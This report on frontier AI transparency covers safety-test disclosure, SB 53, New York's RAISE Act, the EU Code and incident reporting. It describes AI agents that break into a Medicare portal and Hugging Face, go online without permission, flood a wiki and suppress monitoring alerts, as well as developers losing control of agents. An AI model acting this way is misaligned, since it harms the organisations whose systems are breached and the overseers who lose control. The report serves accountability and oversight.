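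Outside testing helps here, but it has limits. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the underlying model before release. METR concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research. But METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and part of its published assessment repeats Anthropic's reports of its own tests. thezvi suspects that Anthropic weakened the final version to stay under the threshold. The difference between versions is weak evidence for that, but Anthropic could clear it up by explaining why they differ.

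### Late cards and moving thresholds

Readers can catch some failures without any technical knowledge. A late model card is the easiest to spot, because the release dates of the model and the card are both public. When Google published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 late, customers had to decide whether to use the model without it. A missing baseline is almost as easy to spot, because the score appears with no comparison.

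A changed threshold is harder to notice, because the reader has to compare the new document with the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. An update may well be an improvement, since early thresholds were often vague and a company that never revised them would be ignoring what it had learned. But a company that changes a threshold just as its models approach it should expect questions. It could answer most of them by publishing the old and new wording side by side, with the reason for the change and the latest test result under each version.

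Companies often haven't done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was making a sensible adjustment or retreating from its commitments.

The researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

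These scores are very low, but the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and some of what they require may not exist yet for AI. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would give a score of 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The novelty of AI doesn't really explain this, since banks and airlines have had internal auditors for a long time.

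The most relevant finding for someone reading test results is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that had no measurable definition. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could lower theirs without breaking any promise.

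The researchers acknowledge that the scoring has limits. It involves some subjective judgement, and it measures whether a framework contains a commitment, which is little evidence that the commitment is good or that the company keeps it. A company with careful practices and a badly written framework would score poorly, but an outsider who has only the framework can't see the company's practices either.

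### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety tests. For the 2025 edition, its researchers, mainly at Stanford, contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They asked the companies to write reports about their own practices. If a company did not, the researchers gathered public information, partly with the help of an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. They then let companies clarify their practices before finalizing the scores.

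Scores ranged from 14 to 95, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the two editions cover different companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so roughly half of the 18-point fall comes from adding the newcomers. Five companies from the 2024 edition also dropped out.

Some of the remaining drop in scores comes from changes to the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that 2025 was the first year the indicators changed, and that the researchers deliberately made several of them harder to meet. A company could therefore have lost points even if it published the same information as before.

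There are still signs of a real decline. Stricter marking probably doesn't fully explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, since Amazon lost only 2. Some companies also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score can partly reflect a company's choice not to take part.

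For a reader interested in security, the results for individual indicators are more informative than the total score or the ranking. About a third of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy use. Companies tended to do better at publishing safety test results, but they often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. A company with a useful system card could therefore score 40 while one with a poor card scored 60.

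The five big American companies in the study that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid looking bad but gain little from standing out. If that's right, a published ranking will push the worst performers among companies that care about their reputation to improve, but it will do little for the other companies, which a legal duty can also reach.

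### What the law requires companies to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to any company that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" companies, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

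A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects the weights of unreleased models and manages risks from models it uses internally. The company has to review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The justification requirement directly addresses the unexplained changes that the SaferAI researchers found.

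Every covered developer also has to publish a *transparency report* no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. The basic report only has to give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers have to add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did under their framework. They can include these in a system card. Publishing the card after the model's release, as happened with Gemini 2.5, would now break the law if the model is large enough for the law to cover.

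Of the nine items in the table above, the law clearly requires the result and arguably the decision. Because it asks only for "summaries," a company could comply while leaving out the number of attempts and the baseline. The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature dropped stronger requirements, including yearly outside audits, that were in an earlier bill the governor had vetoed.

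The ban on false statements may matter more than the reports. No covered developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because it covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it could in principle apply to selective publication, even when every published number is true.

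The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and far less for the biggest developers. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that skips its report does not face it. Large developers can also be penalized for breaking their own framework, which gives them an incentive to promise less in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" gives the attorney general little basis for a lawsuit.

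New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's law, but the legislature rewrote it to be similar. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same size limits as California's law and requires nearly the same framework and reports. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk topic, while California's law requires only that they describe their approach. Penalties for violations after the first can reach $3 million.

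New York also sets up an office to run the scheme, and large developers share its costs. They have to file a *disclosure statement* with the office, which lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety information. A more important difference is the office's power to add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. If summaries prove too thin, New York could require more detail without passing another law.

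In the European Union, more of the information goes to the regulator and less to the public. The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and a company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* quotes the Code's requirement that this report describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing and testing other models. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of the framework and model report only when publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act itself also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data.

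| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Public | Safety framework; report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed |
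| Government only | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full framework and model report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Both American laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents and allow some redaction, and California's protects employees who report problems. The European approach has the advantage that a company can tell a regulator things it could not safely publish. But a report filed with the AI Office gives customers and journalists little beyond some reassurance that a competent official may have read it.

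### Will federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53, the California law, gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, so such a law could affect disclosures planned for 2027.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three federal efforts to override state AI laws: a December 2025 executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, a White House plan for legislation in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. None of these efforts is a statute, so for now companies should assume that the state laws apply.

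A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It covers only developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas, including transparency about risk, which could have weakened both state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a change in November to "floor" pre-emption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. The full text was not yet out at the end of November.

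Industry groups want a single national standard, and they are right that following many slightly different rules is costly. That argument is weaker for test results, because California and New York now ask for almost the same thing and one system card can serve both. Some state legislators worry more about how quickly AI changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a proposed provision that would override state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

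### Models used only inside the company

Both state laws require the public report only at *deployment*, when a developer makes a model available to others. A company can therefore use a powerful new model internally for months, for example to write code or to train its successor, without publishing anything about it. Large developers do have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. In New York, the new office has to agree to any schedule other than the three-month default.

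METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. According to thezvi, that estimate concerned a newer model than Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic was using internally. Someone who read the Mythos 5.2 card to learn how capable Anthropic's AI was would therefore have been reading about an older model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 proposal by Charnock and three colleagues, fills in what the laws leave open. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if the company also sells it. The authors want companies to answer questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Some of the more useful ones are:

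- How does the internal model differ from the ones on sale, especially in areas such as hacking?
- How long does it work without a human steering it: seconds, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to get the model to fool its own monitors?
- Roughly how many employees have access?

They suggest updating test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

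Each answer carries risks. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors learn something about its strategy and may speed up their own work. The authors propose tiered disclosure, with broad summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted evaluators, and think this deals with most of the risks. They are probably right about trade secrets, which a short delay or a rounded figure will often protect. Tiered disclosure works less well for embarrassing facts, because a company that lets a model change its training process with little human review may not want even a regulator to know. The authors concede that they can't remove this problem, but argue that it is in the company's interest to learn about such facts before something goes wrong.

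Some evidence supports that argument. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Companies have also started to write voluntarily about internal use. Anthropic's August risk report has notes on unreleased models, and the GPT-6.2 card has a section on how OpenAI uses the models itself. Readers can check these sections against the list above, starting with how much of the training process a human still reviews.

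## Reporting an incident

A developer may discover an incident weeks after it happened, in old logs or because a stranger complains. At that point the developer may be the only party that knows. It has to decide whom to tell and how soon, usually before it understands exactly what went wrong. An early report may contain errors, but waiting leaves the people affected less time to protect themselves.

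The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warned in May that people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. Its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that all of them can learn from problems and prevent new ones. Incident reporting is formal notice of a qualifying event to a designated government body. Incident response is the practical work of containing and repairing the damage.

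If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's server, the hospital needs to know within hours which server it was and which passwords to change. A regulator needs enough detail to judge whether other hospitals are at risk. Other developers need to know what to look for in their own logs, but not the hospital's name. A single document for all of them would probably reach the hospital too late and reveal too much to the other developers.

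### Noticing and classifying

Noticing an incident can take a lot of work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data on its agents' past activity, using around 7,000 dedicated chips at more than $500,000 a day. AI flags suspicious activity, and people then examine it.

Staff who stop work for every flag will mostly investigate false alarms, and may eventually stop taking flags seriously. But if they wait until they understand a flag before acting, the agent may carry on in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to set a low threshold for telling an internal incident team and a somewhat higher one for telling outsiders.

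Developers can also learn of incidents from other people. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, commits companies that sign it to checking police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to telling users and other companies how to report a problem.

Next, the developer has to decide how serious the event is. The legal definitions are a poor guide. The California Legislature limited SB 53's reporting duty to a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

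- Someone gets at, changes or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

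New York's law has the same list. An incident qualifies only if someone is hurt, the damage is enormous, or the model has deceived its developer. An agent that breaks into a company's server and copies some files will usually fall outside the definition, so a developer that sorts incidents only by the statute will have no category for it.

A company should rate an incident's severity by asking what happened to outsiders, including whether the system entered something it had no permission to enter, whether it could do so again, and whether anyone can still limit the damage. The first answers will often be wrong, so it is safer to start with a high rating. Lowering it later takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, but a company that starts too low may never look at the incident again. It should therefore attach a review date to every low rating.

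### Keeping the records

According to the European Commission's chapter, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten. Developers therefore have to keep logs before anything goes wrong. OpenAI found a June break-in during an August review only because it still had the records.

Once staff suspect an incident, they should copy the evidence before they repair anything, because a repair can overwrite it. They need the exact model version, its instructions and tools, its activity log, and a list of the safeguards that were on. They should also write down who learned what and when, because outsiders will ask about this later. Under the EU Code, companies keep incident documentation for at least five years.

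Keeping more logs has drawbacks, though. They can contain users' private data, and a thief might find working attacks in them. Company lawyers may also worry that the logs could be used as evidence in court. Limiting who can open the logs deals with the first two problems but not the third. A company that destroys logs to keep them out of court is harder to trust.

### Telling those affected

Neither the two American laws nor the EU Code requires the developer to tell the victim. They set deadlines only for notifying an authority. Data breach laws may help, but they usually place the duty on the organisation that held the data, which can't meet it if it doesn't know that anyone got in.

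Notifying the victim early is nearly always better than waiting to send a fuller account, as long as the notice separates what the developer knows from what it is still guessing. Only the victim can search its own logs and close its own flaws, and it may find out in an afternoon what the developer has been trying to reconstruct for weeks. Early notice does carry risks. A vague warning may send the victim's staff looking in the wrong place, and if news of an open flaw leaks, criminals may use it before anyone closes it.

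The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. A developer should phone, ask for the person in charge of security, and keep trying until somebody confirms they have understood it.

### Telling the authority

The legal deadlines differ a good deal:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it |
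| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | The new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
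| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | The same | An update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The EU Code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline is presumably shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach may still be spreading.

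California's 15-day deadline gives a company time to find out what happened. A regulator that hears too early may have to sort through many reports that turn out to be nothing. New York's 72-hour deadline favours speed, and the New York State Senate also defined the start of the reporting period more strictly. Suppose a monitor flags something on Monday, staff have good reason to suspect an incident on Thursday, and they confirm it the following Wednesday. In New York the period starts on Thursday, but a California company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on Wednesday.

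The European version mostly avoids the choice between an early report and a complete one. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, to the best of the company's knowledge. The root cause analysis can come later. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. This means more paperwork, but it seems the best of the three designs because a company can report on time without pretending to be certain.

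Officials will keep most of this information to themselves. The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals from January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from January 2028. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where the public can also file reports. The law requires state officials to review developers' reports but only permits them to review reports from the public.

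The American laws also do little to get incident reports to other countries. California can pass a report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. Apart from arrangements such as the planned US–China channel for AI incidents, foreign governments depend on Washington to tell them.

### Telling other developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum's later post, *Progress Update*, described plans to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

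Sharing incidents early can be very useful because companies run similar tests on similar models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that in the weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The announcement was probably one reason they looked for such incidents. OpenAI staff had seen agents using the internet without permission about two months earlier. A private warning then might have prompted the same searches, although rivals might not have acted on it.

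Developers have reasons to be cautious about reporting an incident. A rival may leak the information or use it to win customers, and a description of an unfixed flaw is dangerous no matter who receives it. Developers can reduce much of this risk by sharing early what to look for and withholding the details of the flaw until it is fixed.

Companies also share less when they think a regulator will see what they share. In *Five Things*, the blogger mattsbiodefense (2026) quotes the Forum's warning that information sharing loses value quickly if participants fear penalties. On this view, governments should separate information sharing between companies from formal reporting. mattsbiodefense agrees, but adds that the Forum's brief reads a bit like an argument for putting its voluntary scheme ahead of regulation. Both points seem right. Separate channels make sense as long as nobody treats a message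 to the Forum as a substitute for a report to the state.

### Publishing and correcting

A public account helps people the developer doesn't know about, such as other victims who can then check their own systems. It also keeps someone else from telling the story first. The case for waiting is that the flaw may still be open and the victim may not be ready for the attention. In the Australian case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready to.

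According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named when it publishes the findings of its long review. If they decline, it publishes a general account of what it found and did. This is considerate to the victims, but it makes the account harder to check, because a reader who doesn't know where an incident happened can't ask the organisation involved.

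First accounts often need correcting. When Australia announced the break-in, officials said that OpenAI's agents might also have interacted with three other websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those contacts appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government websites. It was reasonable for Marles to say what officials knew at the time. A good correction would put the old statement next to the new one and give the date the facts changed, so that readers don't have to compare news stories.

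### The Medicare portal, day by day

Australia's public health insurance scheme is called Medicare, like the American one, and an agency called Services Australia runs it. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. In late November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned into a timeline. Together with a date from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* for the warning to the signals directorate, it gives this sequence, in Australian time:

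| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 29 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily sweep | 1 |
| 14 September | They start checking the flaw, and their security chief warns other executives | 3 |
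| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency | 1 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 4 |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, OpenAI hadn't noticed the break-in, or at least hadn't recorded it. For at least 29 more days, it had a record but didn't tell Australia. The last nine days passed within the Australian government after it was notified. TechRadar counts 84 days from the break-in to the email notifying Australia, but it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. Using the same time zone for both dates gives 83 days.

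The legal clocks apply only to part of this delay. None of them covers the first 54 days, because all three start when the developer learns or suspects something. None covers the day the email sat unread either, since they don't bind the recipient. The 29 days in between would have broken every deadline, if the break-in was the sort of event the rules cover:

| Rule | Due date, counting from 12 August | How late the email was | Was the break-in reportable? |
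| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, imminent danger, 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days | No, nobody's life was at risk |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | Almost certainly not, and the law isn't in force until 2027 |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 17 August | 24 days | Arguable |
| SB 53, ordinary, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | Almost certainly not |

Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. That leaves only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, deceiving the developer. The agent got around the portal's blocks, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI in a way that would qualify.

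The EU Code is less clear. Its five-day deadline explicitly covers cyberattacks, but the Code takes its definition of a serious incident from the AI Act, which refers to serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to Cyprus Mail, the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. A cautious company might have reported the break-in anyway, but the report would have gone to the EU rather than to Australia.

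So even if OpenAI had fully followed all three sets of rules, Australia would probably still have depended on a voluntary email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that without the email the break-in "might not have been discovered".

The email was better than its reception suggests. It explained how the model had got in, said that the model had read parts of program files and written a small test file, and offered a briefing. It also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, which is more careful than saying there had been no access. However, it called the matter a "security vulnerability" and went to a mailbox where members of the public report flaws. Someone sorting through that mailbox could easily have taken it for another tip about a possible weakness, rather than a report that an intruder had already used one.

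A much shorter message on 12 August would have helped more. It could have said, "On 19 June one of our AI agents got into your Medicare statistics portal without permission. We don't yet know everything it read. Please check your server logs for that morning. We'll phone your security chief today and write again on Friday."

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. This was a poor reason for a 29-day silence, because Services Australia held many of those facts in its own logs. Kwon said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and to go through the right channels so that several parts of a government hear about the incident.

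Prime Minister Albanese complained about both the delay and the public mailbox. The government was still considering compulsory reporting when Kwon testified. In November, as The Standard reported, Albanese announced that reporting would become compulsory, with legislation due in 2027. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said in October that Singapore and other countries had asked the big AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, agreed with the aim but gave no deadline. He said the company contacts the affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", and that it was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline.

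That doesn't quite fit what Kwon told the Australians. A company that waits until it is confident could take another 29 days and still say it had acted immediately. Lehane also pointed out that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to know at once, but a developer can send a short notice first and the analysis when it is ready, and a government that only wants the analysis can ignore the notice. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, was a little more specific at the Australian hearing, saying the company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

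### Hugging Face: when outsiders were told

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in much faster, but the details came out in stages. Most of these dates come from Axios's account of OpenAI's technical report:

- Late May: an OpenAI team sees agents using an unapproved message board and going online without permission. The company tells nobody outside.
- 27 June: a security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the message board. They decide that the test can continue.
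- 21 July: OpenAI announces the break-in. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, notes that Hugging Face had itself detected and stopped the activity.
- August: OpenAI gives technical details at Black Hat, a security conference.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes the full technical report. An outside investigation accompanied the company's own.

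The public therefore heard of the break-in 24 days after the June alert, and the full report, which included the earlier warnings, came another 36 days later. Anyone who read only the July announcement could have thought that the company had no warning. The report also named more victims, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and said that the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Companies rarely volunteer such admissions, and this one deserves some credit.

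A short announcement followed by a long report is a good pattern. The announcement would have been better if it had mentioned the May and June warnings, or at least said that OpenAI was still checking for earlier signs.

Another episode from the same period makes OpenAI's openness look more selective. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

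OpenAI may not have had a settled rule for disclosing incidents at the time. Two of the cases could suggest that it discloses what others are about to find out anyway, since Hugging Face already knew about its break-in and hardly anyone was watching the wiki. But in the Medicare email, OpenAI reported a break-in that Australia might never have found.

### Incidents that stay out of sight

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Most of these incidents have never been in the news, so public records give only a rough picture of what goes wrong.

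The best-known public record of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55% rise can't show that AI became 55% more dangerous.

The database doesn't count how often people use AI. If use doubled over the same year, incidents per use fell by about 22%. The database also depends largely on press coverage, so the total goes up when journalists take more interest, and an incident that a company keeps to itself doesn't appear. Incidents can also enter the record long after they happen. The Medicare break-in took place in June, but no public database could have listed it before late September.

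The definition of an incident affects the count even more. The OECD's separate monitor recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300 a month. At that rate it would record at least 3,600 a year, about ten times the other database's total for 2025, so the two projects can't both be measuring how often AI goes wrong. Both are still useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of failure, and a developer can check them for incidents involving its own models.

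The new state summaries may not add much. In 2026 OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If few or none of these cases meet the definition of a critical safety incident, California's first yearly summary could be nearly empty. A separate count of near misses, with a much lower threshold, would be more informative.

### Protection for those who report

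Aviation has such a system, and it began because a safety warning stayed within one airline. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

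The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then invited pilots to report their mistakes. Many didn't trust it because it could also punish them. In 1976 it handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to fine pilots. NASA removes the names and publishes lessons from the reports. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days, the FAA can still record the violation but normally imposes no fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

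AI law offers much less protection. The European Commission's chapter states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records requests, but its reporting section doesn't bar the attorney general from using them in court.

That gap became more important on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500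 penalty for each violation of the competition law.

Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI itself. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as saying the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are the cases OpenAI had reported to the attorney general's office, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report from the following month. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

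In an interview with Buie-Moltz in the summer, the Darden business professor Timothy Laseter said the worst scenario would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically lead to punishment. Suppose a company expects that reporting a break-in will cost it $10 million in legal trouble, and sees a one in ten chance that anyone finds out if it stays silent. If only money matters, silence is cheaper unless the penalty for getting caught is above $100 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

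But the case for the lawsuit is also fairly strong. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed warnings. If that's true, it would be wrong to excuse the company because it later described the results honestly. Even the aviation scheme gives no protection after an accident. It is also unclear how much OpenAI volunteered, because Bonta's office had subpoenaed it in October. And the complaint alleges that the full extent of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI hasn't been transparent, so the state is objecting to what the company withheld as well as using what it disclosed.

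The aviation scheme wouldn't work for AI without changes. There are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess who had sent an anonymous report. A pilot is also an individual who could lose a licence, while an AI developer is a company that decides how much to spend on safety.

The scheme would fit near misses better, such as the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May. Developers could report these in confidence to a body with no power to punish them, and a prosecutor would have to build any case from other evidence. Once a system has got into someone else's property, the developer should have to tell the victim and the authorities within a fixed time. A court could reduce the penalty for a company that reported promptly and greatly increase it for one that kept quiet. Chris Parker, another Darden professor, sees a similar balance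 in product recalls, where companies need both a reason to come forward and credible consequences if they don't.

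## Deciding what to withhold

A report that helps one hospital fix a vulnerability in its network can also help a criminal break into another hospital with the same vulnerability. Developers and governments therefore have good reasons to withhold some information. But they can also cite security to withhold information that is only expensive or awkward to release, and outsiders often can't tell whether the security concern is real.

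### Four reasons for secrecy

Some information, such as working instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, would give attackers a new way to do harm. Most of the people at risk are outside the company, so it can't simply accept the risk on their behalf. It has to keep the information secret until someone repairs the flaw, or indefinitely if nobody can.

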